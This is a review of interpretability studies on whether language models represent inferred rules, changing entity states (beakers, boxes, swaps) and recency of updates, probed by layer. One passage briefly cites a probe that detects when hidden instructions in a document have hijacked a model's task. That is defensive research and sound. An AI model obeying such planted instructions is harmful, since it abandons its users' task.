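Some rules map an input to an arbitrary label, such as @ for positive film reviews and # for negative ones. The model has to both judge the review and choose the symbol. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* that these steps tend to happen at different layers.

They gave models eight labeled examples followed by a new text to classify. With ordinary labels, the model prefers "positive" to "negative" when

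(e₊ − e₋) · h > 0

where h is the final hidden state and e₊ and e₋ are the output matrix's vectors for the two words. The model therefore needs hidden states that some direction can separate by class, and that direction has to line up with e₊ − e₋. Yang and colleagues measured the first property, *separability*, with a linear probe at each layer. They called the second *alignment*.

In Llama2-70B, separability rose in the early layers and then leveled off, while alignment rose sharply in later layers. Without examples in the prompt, separability was almost as high, but the model's accuracy was about 80 points lower. The examples mainly helped the model express a distinction already present in its hidden states, so a sentiment probe would score about the same whether or not the prompt had established a rule.

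When the researchers replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, accuracy fell and the late rise in alignment was much weaker. The two phases were still visible, because the number of directions along which the hidden states varied first grew and then shrank. The researchers also disabled the 10 percent of attention heads that most strongly attended to labels in the earlier examples. Accuracy fell from 80.6 to 2.5 percent, but separability hardly changed, so a sentiment probe could succeed on a model that almost never gives the right label.

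If @ means "positive" in every prompt, a probe trained to predict the symbol may only be predicting the sentiment. Reversing the mapping in half of the prompts prevents this, but the symbol is then the XOR of sentiment and mapping. A linear probe could recover the sentiment and the mapping at a layer where it cannot yet recover the symbol.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, observed this kind of delay in multiple-choice questions. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict which of four options was right. During training, the options were always lettered A to D in order, so a probe could learn either the right option's position or its letter. The researchers then shuffled the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes.

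At the line break after the last option, middle-layer probes could still identify the right option's position but not its new letter. At the tokens just before the answer, late-layer probes identified the letter almost perfectly but failed on the position. A researcher who probed only the line break might have concluded that the model no longer stored which letter went with which option, when it just hadn't retrieved the letter yet.

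Changing the part of the hidden state that these probes read had almost no effect on the answer at the line break, but a strong effect at the final token before the letter. A different edit worked earlier, using a probe trained to tell, at the end of each option, whether that option was right. When the researchers swapped the probe scores of the right option and a wrong one, Llama's output moved 75 to 87 percent of the way toward the letter of the option newly marked as right, as measured by that letter's logit, and Qwen's moved 38 to 45 percent. This fits the model first marking an option as right and later finding its letter.

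### Switching the rule partway through

In all of these experiments, one rule applies throughout the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses prompts that mix two rules. The models had to infer what "?" meant from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14," but one example followed a different operation from the rest. When the conflicting example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, 81 percent of the wrong answers followed that example's rule.

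Linear probes detected both operations, most clearly from early to middle layers. But Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect whether any of the examples followed a given operation, so it could not show which operation the model would apply. Also, the rule in force was the one most examples followed, and their order did not matter. A probe in *Get my drift?* (2024) comes closer to detecting a switch. It compares a model's activations before and after it reads a document to detect whether hidden instructions in the document have changed the model's task. It detects a change but does not identify which rule now applies.

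Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, switched the rule partway through a prompt and probed for the one in force. On each trial, the model saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "zir," and answered "left" or "right." A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and an incorrect one earned nothing. The correct answers for all four words reversed at unannounced points. A model that had memorized each word's answer would have to relearn all four, but one that had inferred two opposite rules could switch all its answers after a single mistake.

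In some sessions, open-weight models showed this faster adjustment, getting almost every answer wrong on the first trial after a switch and about 80 percent right on the next, although Zeng and Wang had selected these sessions for high accuracy on that second trial. Zeng and Wang took hidden states before each new word appeared and again just before the response, and tested whether a classifier for the current rule still worked on combinations of response and reward that it had not seen in training. In sessions with fast adjustment, the models represented the rule in a more general form, mainly in middle to higher layers. Training the higher layers to have this structure made such sessions 2.7 times as common.

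This is good evidence that models can represent a rule they have inferred, but a probe could also do well without detecting such a rule. If "baf, left" has just earned money, that trial alone reveals the current rule. The latest feedback always agrees with the rule in force except just after a switch, so the probe could simply be recovering the latest rewarded pairing.

A stricter test needs prompts in which the latest examples sometimes follow a rule that no longer applies. Suppose one rule is to give a country's capital and the other is to give its largest city. Each prompt has four examples of each rule, followed by a notice:

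| Order of the examples | Notice | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, then largest city | Continue with the second rule | Largest city |
| Capital, then largest city | Return to the first rule | Capital |
| Largest city, then capital | Continue with the second rule | Capital |
| Largest city, then capital | Return to the first rule | Largest city |

If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, a probe that detects only which rules are present, which rule came last or which notice appeared will be right half the time. A probe that combines the order and the notice linearly can classify at most three of the four kinds correctly. Accuracy reliably above 0.75 would therefore mean that the hidden state already combines the order and the notice.

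The examples have to use countries whose capital is not their largest city. "Brazil: Brasília" shows that the rule is to give the capital, because the largest city is São Paulo, whereas "France: Paris" fits both rules. Questions that test which rule the model follows have to use such countries too. Questions about France are still useful for testing the probe, because the model should answer "Paris" under either rule. If the probe can still distinguish the rules on those questions, it can't be doing so by reading the upcoming answer.

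The researcher should also probe at the end of the notice, before any country has been named. Probing earlier positions could show how the model's representation changes as the examples arrive. In small transformers trained on linear regression, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found information about the task at the output of each example. Each of these positions also attended to the previous example's output, so the model could update the information with each new example. If larger models do the same, a probe at the cities' names should begin to indicate the second rule soon after the first example of that rule.

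## Whether state is kept up to date or assembled when asked

The same question of timing applies to individual values as to rules. A model could update its record of every item after each change, or it could leave the statements as they are and work out one item's value when asked about it.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) made an influential case that models track changing state. It studied BART and T5, which pair an encoder that reads the input with a decoder that writes a continuation. Tokens in an encoder can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike tokens in models such as Llama. The hidden states for "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect an instruction to drain that beaker that appears several sentences later.

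The beakers come from Alchemy, a dataset in which each text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then froze them and trained a linear probe. For each beaker, the probe averaged the hidden states over that beaker's opening description, applied a linear map, and chose the possible final contents whose encoding best matched the result. The other dataset came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. There, a bilinear probe used the hidden states at all mentions of the objects involved to classify statements such as "the key is in the chest" as true, false or unknown.

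| Percent exactly right | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, single objects or pairs | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

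Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading such scores as a share of the *headroom*, the distance between what simple inputs already predict and what the full input could predict. The Alchemy texts determine the final contents, so the ceiling is 100 percent. If the floor is the 62.7 percent from assuming that nothing changed, BART's 75.0 percent covers

(75.0 − 62.7) / (100 − 62.7) = 0.33

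or a third of the headroom. In TextWorld, with the higher floor of 81.8 percent, the share is 0.74.

On BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3 percent of the beakers whose contents had not changed and 44.6 percent of those whose contents had. It therefore got more than half of the changed beakers right, whereas guessing that nothing changed gets all of them wrong. But 63 percent of its wrong answers were "empty," so some of its successes may come from returning "empty" for any beaker that an instruction acts on. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) describes a later reanalysis, which found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

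In Alchemy, the information was concentrated in the beaker's own description, especially at the color word. Probes on another beaker's description scored barely above 32.4 percent. In TextWorld, the information was more spread out, and reading an object's state from mentions of a random other object lowered the score by only one to three points.

Li and colleagues also showed that the decoder uses this information. They encoded one text in which the first beaker is drained and another in which the second is drained, then copied the encoding of the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the hidden states contain the final contents, the combined encoding should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with this 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 percent without the copying. For BART, the figures were 57.7 and 20.4 percent.

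These results are good evidence that the encoders represented some consequences of the instructions. They don't show that the models updated a record sentence by sentence, because an encoder has the whole text available at every layer.

### Probing for seven boxes or for one

Tang and colleagues tested this in models that read from left to right. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one between boxes. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the," and the probes read the hidden state at "the."

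The global probe assigned each of the 100 possible objects to one of the seven boxes or to "not present," so chance accuracy was about 0.12. The local probe covered only the box in question, and a third, the mention probe, detected whether the object had occurred in the text. Because most objects are absent from any given text, the researchers also computed accuracy over the mentioned objects alone.

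By that measure, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 at every layer, while the local probes came close to 0.9 against a stated chance level of 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the hidden state contained information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 makes the local probes look better than they are. With seven boxes, about six in seven of the mentioned objects are not in any given box, so a probe that always answered "no" would score about 0.86. An appendix gives more informative figures. The local probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in a box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed there were really there. A box never holds more than three of the 100 objects, so random guesses would be right at most 3 percent of the time.

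The model may update a box's contents when it reads the sentence that changes them, then retrieve the result when asked. To test this, the researchers trained probes at the box number in each operation, where the model has just read everything needed to update that box. For CodeLlama, these probes found 29 percent of the box's objects, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were correct. For Llama, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. However, the researchers probed only the final layer here, because the probes at "the" did best near the end of the network. At a token in the middle of the text, the final layer mainly serves to predict the next word, so probes on a middle layer might have done better.

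Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once the question specifies the box. If the model instead applied the changes one after another at the last token, using successive layers, probes for the box's earlier contents should peak in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but they did not.

One weakness is that CodeLlama usually failed the task. Excluding empty boxes, it listed a box's exact contents in only 2 to 29 percent of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. In a simpler test with one added object, it often named either the original object or the new one, but rarely both. Including only texts that the model got right in the layer-by-layer results partly addresses this. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama correctly answered 91 percent of the questions about boxes with one change, but the probing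 experiments used prompts without examples, and on those it answered only 29 percent correctly. Drożdż and Heilbron found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B almost always correctly identified where objects ended up in short stories with up to four objects and four locations. Global probes on models and texts like these would be a fairer test of whether successful tracking needs a running record.

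### A tag that removes an object everywhere

If a model gathers statements only when asked, it needs some way to leave out objects described as removed. Tang and colleagues found that mentioning an object's removal lowers its rank among the candidate answers, even when it was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

They then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as nonexistent, existing or removed. The probes succeeded at two positions in a removal sentence, the object's name and the box number. To find out which signal affected the answer, the researchers erased the directions the probes had learned, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer made the removed object reappear in the answer. Erasing them at the box number did not, although the probes had been slightly more accurate there.

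The model apparently attaches a "removed" tag to the object rather than to its place in a particular box. In the original dataset this works, because each object occurs in only one box. It should fail when the same object legitimately belongs somewhere else, so the researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits it |
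|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the object in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation and 73 percent in the second. Erasing the tag helped in only 24 percent of failures when the text had put the object back, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

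These failures would be hard to explain if the model kept an accurate list for every box. A similar failure with lockers would be if reading "Ben no longer has locker 52" made the model less likely to answer 52 even when asked for the locker of Cleo, who took it over afterward.

### Models that do compose changes

Transformers can learn to combine changes over successive layers. Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 reshuffles of three or five objects, training them to output the arrangement after every reshuffle. The share of arrangements that a linear probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it would if the models merged neighboring reshuffles in pairs, then merged the pairs. Because 2⁷ is 128, seven rounds of merging are enough for 100 reshuffles. Experiments that copied hidden states between runs also supported this account.

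Some of the models also used a shortcut. Any reshuffle is equivalent to an even or odd number of swaps, and a model can work out this *parity* for a whole sequence in a few layers by counting the odd reshuffles. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and knowing the parity narrows these to three. These models computed the parity early and worked out the rest by merging. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce models with different methods. Models without the shortcut generally did better on long sequences.

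Even these models don't carry an up-to-date arrangement from one word to the next. At a middle layer, the hidden state holds the combined effect of the last few reshuffles, such as "the first object moves to third place." This combined effect gives the current arrangement only when it includes every reshuffle from the start of the sequence. A probe for arrangements would therefore fail at a late position in a middle layer, even though the model had already done much of the computation.

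Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behaved differently because the box texts name the objects that each operation affects. A model can answer "watch" by finding the sentence that put the watch in the box, but no single reshuffle shows where an object ends up. Training probably matters too, because the permutation models had to produce the current arrangement at every step, while an ordinary language model reading about boxes rarely has to state the contents of all seven. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

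### Swaps that the model resolves at the end

A swap in plain English lies between these cases, because it does not name the objects that change places. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items of Box S and Box R and asks what Box R contains. A model could rewrite its bindings right after the swap. Or it could keep the original ones and, when asked about R, look up what S contained. If *k* is the binding tag of the box in the question and the swap involves the boxes with tags *i* and *j*, this second method replaces *k* with

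ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

and retrieves the object whose original tag is ρ(k).

The researchers copied hidden states between runs of Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock reached the answer from its first mention without passing through the swap sentence, while information about the two boxes did pass through that sentence. To test for a rewritten record, they replaced the hidden state at the period after the swap with the state from a run with a different swap, then asked about each box in turn. A complete record should have changed the answers about every box affected, but the replacement had only a local effect, on the box that the text's original question asked about. Replacing the state at the final colon had a stronger effect for all the boxes. The weak effect at the period is better evidence, because the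 state just before the answer would contain the answer under either account.

They also identified the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. In the other three models, similarly small sets of heads reached 71 to 91 percent. One group of the 38 heads selects which position in the text to read from. The researchers copied only this group's attention pattern from a text that listed Box S before Box R, so that the answer was the first object instead of the second. The score of the rabbit, the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. In a separate test, they copied the pattern from a text with the boxes in their original order but different objects. This raised the score of the other text's object by only 0.26,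 so the heads had transferred a location rather than an object.

So the naming of objects can't fully explain why models don't update their stored state. But most of these texts had a single swap, which a model can handle by redirecting one lookup. After five swaps involving the same boxes, it would have to apply five redirections in the right order, as in the permutation problem.

### A state that the text never mentions

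In all of these tasks, the answer appears somewhere in the text. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B instead used a state that never appears in the text. It simulated about 4,000 sessions on a login page where three failed attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and any forbidden action puts the session permanently in a "rule broken" state. There were six possible states, counting zero, one and two failures separately. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

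The model seems to keep the state up to date as events arrive. After each event, before the model had been asked anything, a linear probe recovered the state 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that had only the words and 20 percent for always choosing the most common state. In sessions where the same events in another order would have led to a different state, the probe was right 80.8 percent of the time, while a method that ignores order can be right at most 60.4 percent of the time.

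The probe may only be detecting which of the two events came last, which is enough to distinguish "logged in" from "logged out" and to beat any method that ignores order. The number of failures is harder to detect because it can't be determined from the latest event alone. In the cases where order mattered, the probe correctly distinguished two failures from a locked account 50.8 percent of the time, the same as guessing, and no layer did meaningfully better. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this only to 56 percent.

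The errors also depended on irrelevant text. The probe correctly identified "two failures" 82 percent of the time right after a failed attempt, but only 10 percent of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly returned "locked." The model may drift toward "locked" over those turns, or the probe may have learned to treat a long quiet stretch as a sign of a locked account. A further check favors the second explanation. Two new probes, trained on separate halves of the sessions, agreed on only 34 percent of the cases that the original probe got wrong. If the hidden states had contained a definite but mistaken count, both probes should usually have found it.

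### What a failed global probe rules out

A failed global probe shows that a linear readout of one vector does not give the chosen labels, but the model may still have a global state. Linear probes for disc color failed on Othello models, for example, yet when the labels were relative to the player, the whole board was readable from a single vector from the end of the fourth layer onward, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts. An Othello model needs the whole board because the legal moves depend on discs all over it.

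A global probe could also fail because it has too little training data. Tang and colleagues describe samples of about 5,000 texts for these probes. If each text mentions about ten of the 100 objects, a given object is in a given box in only about 70 texts, and the hidden state has thousands of components. But the local probes used the same vectors and had about as few positive examples, and they still found most of the objects in the box. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two kinds of probe.

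It is harder to rule out that the state is stored in a nonlinear format. On Alchemy, Li, Nye and Andreas's linear probe recovered the complete state from BART in 7.6 percent of texts, but a full BART decoder trained for the purpose recovered it in 53.5 percent. The same kind of decoder got none right on an encoder with random weights, so it needed something that the trained encoder supplied. This may not have been the final state, since useful encodings of the separate instructions might have been enough for the decoder to work out the state itself.

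*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows that a decoder can track state itself. The stories involve four people who carry three objects among six rooms. From Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of each sentence, a linear probe found an object's location 42.0 percent of the time. A larger decoder estimated where each person was and who held each object, learned when these facts change between sentences, and applied the rule that an object moves with its holder. It reached 98.1 percent. When Liu replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence's words, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, the decoder reached 98.5 percent, so it could have done all the tracking. If a stronger decoder succeeds where a linear probe fails, a researcher should also run it on the input embeddings before concluding that the model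 tracks the state.

Copying hidden states avoids the problem of format, because the copy includes everything in the vector, whether or not it is encoded linearly. The weak effect Oh and Demberg found at the period is therefore stronger evidence than any failed probe that the period doesn't hold a complete record. But it doesn't rule out a record spread over many tokens, with each box's current contents stored where the text last mentioned that box. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by probing at the box numbers, though only in the final layer.

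A researcher could test for a spread-out record by blocking attention from the question to every sentence except the latest one about the box. For example, the text might put a watch into a box that already holds a peach. If the model updated its record at that point, it could still answer "peach and watch." If it assembles the contents only when asked, it should leave out the peach. Blocking attention may disrupt the model in other ways, so the researcher should also try the same block on boxes that the text mentions only once, where the model should still answer correctly under either account.

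## Recency: whether activations mark what came last

A model has to distinguish Ben's second locker number from his first, whether it keeps a running record or assembles the answer when asked. Guo and colleagues show that if a variable takes *m* different values in random order and a model scores each assignment only by its content, ignoring order, the model will pick the latest value 1/*m* of the time. With eight old values and one current one, such a model would be right 11 percent of the time. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right 38 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the length of the prompt. It must therefore use some information about order.

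That information could signal position, such as "fifth statement," or replacement, meaning that 91 took the place of 52. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a later record as replacing an earlier one only if it gives a different current value for the same attribute of the same entity. A later statement that "Ben still has locker 52" therefore replaces nothing, and "Dev now has locker 25" doesn't change Ben's number.

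Recency can also mean the order in which a model learned things in training. If it learned about one person early and another late, its hidden states may reflect that order. This signal can't show which of Ben's two numbers came last in the text, because the model's weights don't change while it reads.

### Answers after many updates

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock," and then asked for the latest value in every category. They shuffled the updates but never updated the same category twice in a row. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling.

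The type of error also changed with the number of updates. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. With more updates, they came from much further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt, although many errors were still values from the first few updates.

Adding updates also lengthens the prompt, so Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick answered almost perfectly for two categories but got less than 5 percent right for 46. Length alone can't explain this drop, but the model also had to give more answers. In a cleaner control by Guo and colleagues, several large models that made mistakes after 64 revisions of one variable answered every question correctly in equally long prompts without revisions.

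Wang and Sun's models correctly stated that the answer was at the very end of the stream, but this hardly changed their accuracy. After an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a category, models' errors clustered on values from just before it.

Those tests ended in May 2025, and some later models stay accurate after far more updates. When Guo and colleagues tested models on 36 prompts that each contained 256 old values of one variable, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32.

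Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94 percent on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25 percent for first values and 3 percent for latest values. Every model had a higher overall score on first values, though the gap varied widely. Out of a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values, while o1 scored 186 and 22. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers favor early tokens because every later token can attend to them. If so, Claude's scores suggest that a model can learn to overcome most of this bias.

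Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry with sequences they call dynamic knowledge instances, each of which pairs one cue with a series of values. In the artificial sequences, which had 32 to 512 values, accuracy on the earliest value stayed high while accuracy on the latest fell. The gap widened quickly up to 128 values and, for many models, leveled off from 256. It also appeared in real sequences, such as the presidents of Italy, though these averaged only about nine values. Llama-3.1-8B gave the earliest value correctly 96 percent of the time and the latest 76 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 99 and 88 percent.

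### Which old value intrudes

The studies disagree about which old value a model gives by mistake:

| Study | What the model had to give | Where the wrong old values came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Sun | Latest values, usually of 46 categories | Just before the current value with few updates, much earlier with many |
| Chattaraj and Raj | First or latest values in 46 categories | For latest values: early with three values per category, near the midpoint on average with many |
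| Qiao and colleagues | Earliest and latest values of one cue | With 32 values: early for Llama-3.1-8B, near the end for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Guo and colleagues | Current value of one variable | In artificial lists of updates: often the most recent old value, never the first |

Most of the evidence for the last row comes from Qwen2.5-7B. When this model wrongly gave an old value, it gave the most recent one in all 54 cases with two old values, 81 percent of cases with four and 44 percent of cases with eight. Picking among the old values at random would give 50, 25 and 12.5 percent.

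Chattaraj and Raj's evidence that models wrongly return early values is limited. When they asked for the latest of three values, the wrong values that models gave had an average position of 0.12. If the scale runs from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last, an even choice between the two old values would average 0.25, so models favored the first. But models answered about 94 percent of these questions correctly, so they rarely made this error. With more values, the average moved toward the midpoint, as it would if models chose evenly among old values.

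Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues gave two models the same prompts, but the models' errors tended in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues found a smaller difference between models in dialogues with two to six old values, none repeated later. When Qwen answered with an old value, it gave the most recent one 67 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 44 to 61 percent for Llama.

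The form of the question may matter too. Qiao and colleagues' prompt asks for both values in one answer, the earliest first, so the model must give the latest value just after writing an early one. Wang and Sun usually asked about many categories at once, whereas Guo and colleagues asked about one variable. Repetition also has a large effect. When a dialogue mentioned one old value again near the question, that value made up at least 94.5 percent of the answers that gave an old value in both of Guo and colleagues' models. Researchers would have to vary these differences one at a time with the same models to find out which matter most.

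### Signals of order in the activations

Qiao and colleagues also compared activations on right and wrong answers. They took the position *a* where the answer begins and computed three scores for each candidate value *t*, whose tokens in the list form the set P(t):

attention(t) = average of A(a, j) over j in P(t)

similarity(t) = cosine of h(a) and the average of h(j) over j in P(t)

logit(t) = average of z(j) over j in P(t)

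A(a, j) is the attention weight from the answer position to token *j*, h is a hidden state, and z(j) is the model's output score for the token at *j*. The researchers averaged the attention scores over heads or layers and the similarity scores over layers.

With 32 values, attention, similarity and logit scores all peaked at the latest value when the models answered correctly. On wrong answers, similarity and logit scores were much flatter. Qwen's attention still concentrated near the end but spread over neighboring values, while Llama's was skewed toward early values. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the models lacked stable evidence for the latest value, but note that these measurements are correlational.

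Averaging across trials could produce much of this flattening. Suppose that on every wrong trial, similarity is 0.9 for the value the model gives and 0.5 for the other 31. If the wrong answers are spread evenly across the 31 old values, the average at each of them is about 0.51, even though every trial had a sharp peak. Qwen was often highly confident when it was wrong, which suggests such peaks existed. Researchers could check this by aligning the curves on the value the model gave instead of on position in the list.

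The similarity score may also be high simply because the words match. Qiao and colleagues define the answer position as the first token of the value in the output. If h(a) is the hidden state at that token, it will resemble the hidden state of the same word in the list, whatever the model represents about order. The peak on Qwen's correct answers was already clear in the first six layers, as we would expect if it came from matching words.

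There is stronger evidence for a signal that counts from the start of a list. Zhou models the hidden state after a question about fact number *p* as

h = c + a(p) + ε

where c depends on the text, a(p) is an "address" that all texts share, and ε is noise. The addresses follow the order of the facts, not their distance in tokens. Later addresses lie closer together, and the first is the easiest to reach. If the model reads the fact with the nearest address, the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and the nearest competing address is *d* away, the model can be right at most 98 percent of the time when *d* is 4σ and 69 percent when *d* equals σ.

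Such a code could help explain why models keep the earliest value and lose the latest. The first value has the same, well-separated address in every text, while the latest may be third in one text and three-hundredth in another. But Zhou's lists contain no updates, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Dai and colleagues found that a linear fit could predict the place numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 from hidden states, as well as other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27. They conclude that the model encodes order rather than exact numbers. A scrambled sequence would be a useful comparison, because a linear fit can reproduce any four numbers if each place has its own direction.

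The way attention encodes position does not guarantee a preference for recent values. Many models use rotary encoding, which makes the match score between two tokens depend on their distance. Guo and colleagues prove that for tokens with the same content, this score can't keep falling indefinitely as distance grows. In their simplest example, it rises and falls with a period of ten tokens. A current value one token from the question gets about six times as much attention as an old value five tokens away. If both are five tokens further away, the old value gets about six times as much attention as the current one. A model can still prefer later assignments if it learns to do so.

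Guo and colleagues also tested whether two linear scores, one for identity (which variable a value belongs to) and one for recency, could predict a model's answers in new dialogues. Identity alone predicted 79.2 percent of Qwen's answers and 67.4 percent of Llama's. Adding recency lowered these figures to 43.0 and 39.6 percent, while scores fitted to randomized labels predicted 12.5 to 16.6 percent. The combined rule never predicted that a model would give another variable's value, although both models sometimes did.

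These results are evidence against the idea that models answer by simply adding identity and recency, but not against the presence of a recency signal. Qwen answered about 41 percent of the questions correctly, so a rule that always chose the current value would have matched its answers about as often as the combined rule did. The recency score may have predicted the correct answer well while predicting Qwen's answers poorly.

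### Order of learning in training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for traces of when a model had learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias so that Llama-3.2-1B could not recognize anyone. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn, for five passes. They then prompted the model with a question about each alias that had not appeared in training, such as what the alias stands for, and averaged the hidden states at the question's last token for each group.

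In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages, or centroids, lay close to a straight line in the exact order of training. This held in four runs with different aliases, and the four lines were roughly parallel. The main axis is the difference between the first and last centroids, which fixes the order of those two but not of the four in between. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth centroids also put all six in order. The line's straightness is partly a product of the projection, since another view shows a slight curve. The differences are also subtle, as the plane that captures most of the variation among the centroids contains only about 1 percent of the variation among individual hidden states.

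Linear probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with over 90 percent accuracy on people left out of the probes' training, where guessing would score 50 percent. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse," accuracy was about 80 percent. Accuracy fell to 50 percent when the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, used a model without fine-tuning or shuffled the probes' labels.

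The signal seems to combine recency with other effects of the training history, rather than simply reflecting when an alias first appeared. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's centroid moved to the most recent end of the line. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also pushed its centroid in that direction, and aliases the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. After 30 further passes over all six groups mixed together, the model had seen every group equally recently, but the centroids were still in their original order, although probe accuracy had fallen to about 63 percent.

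The recency signal could also be a by-product of simpler differences, such as larger activations for recently learned aliases, or lower loss or greater confidence when the model predicts text about them. To check, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model trained on two groups in turn and sorted the examples into bins by six statistics of the hidden state, including its magnitude. They then trained probes on equal numbers of early and late examples from each bin. At eight of the last ten token positions, this balancing lowered accuracy no more than training on a random sample of the same size.

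Balancing seven logit statistics that reflect confidence had a similarly limited effect, as did balancing the model's loss on earlier tokens. Statistics from 20 sampled continuations of each prompt explained several points of accuracy at most of the positions. These checks rule out the simplest explanations, but not a more general signal of familiarity that the statistics don't capture.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two-stage model to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8 percent of the time on aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore learn to output this information, but the result doesn't show that it used the information before fine-tuning.

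The main result also does not show that a model can distinguish which of two conflicting facts about one person it learned last, because each person belonged to only one group. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage of a given question only about 60 percent of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

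### Separating "latest" from "later in the text"

A probe at the number tokens can't recover replacements that come later, but it may still seem to detect which numbers are final, because position is a good clue. Suppose 12 statements give four people three numbers each, in random order. The number in statement *p* is its owner's latest with probability

(p − 1)(p − 2) / 110

Suppose a prompt gives three numbers for each of four people, in twelve statements arranged in random order. The chance that a statement gives its person's latest number rises with its position, from zero for the first two statements to 27 percent for the seventh and 100 percent for the last. A probe that labels the last four numbers "latest" and the others "not latest" will be right 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for always answering "not latest." It can do this without any information about which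 number belongs to which person.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a probe for a box's place in a list of 20, with a second probe for the object in the box as a control. The objects appear in random places, which separates position from content. But each box appears only once, so the experiment doesn't test replacement.

A better place to look for replacement is the period after a new assignment. The researcher can keep that sentence and its position the same and change only what came before:

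| Earlier statement | Effect of "Ben has locker 91." |
|---|---|
| Ben has locker 52. | Replaces Ben's number |
| Ben has locker 91. | Confirms Ben's number |
| Dev has locker 52. | Gives Ben his first number |
| Ben has desk 52. | Gives Ben his first locker |

A position signal is the same in all four cases, so it won't reveal the answer. Individual words won't either if the names, objects and numbers vary from text to text. The hidden state then has to reflect whether the two statements concern the same person's locker and whether the numbers differ.

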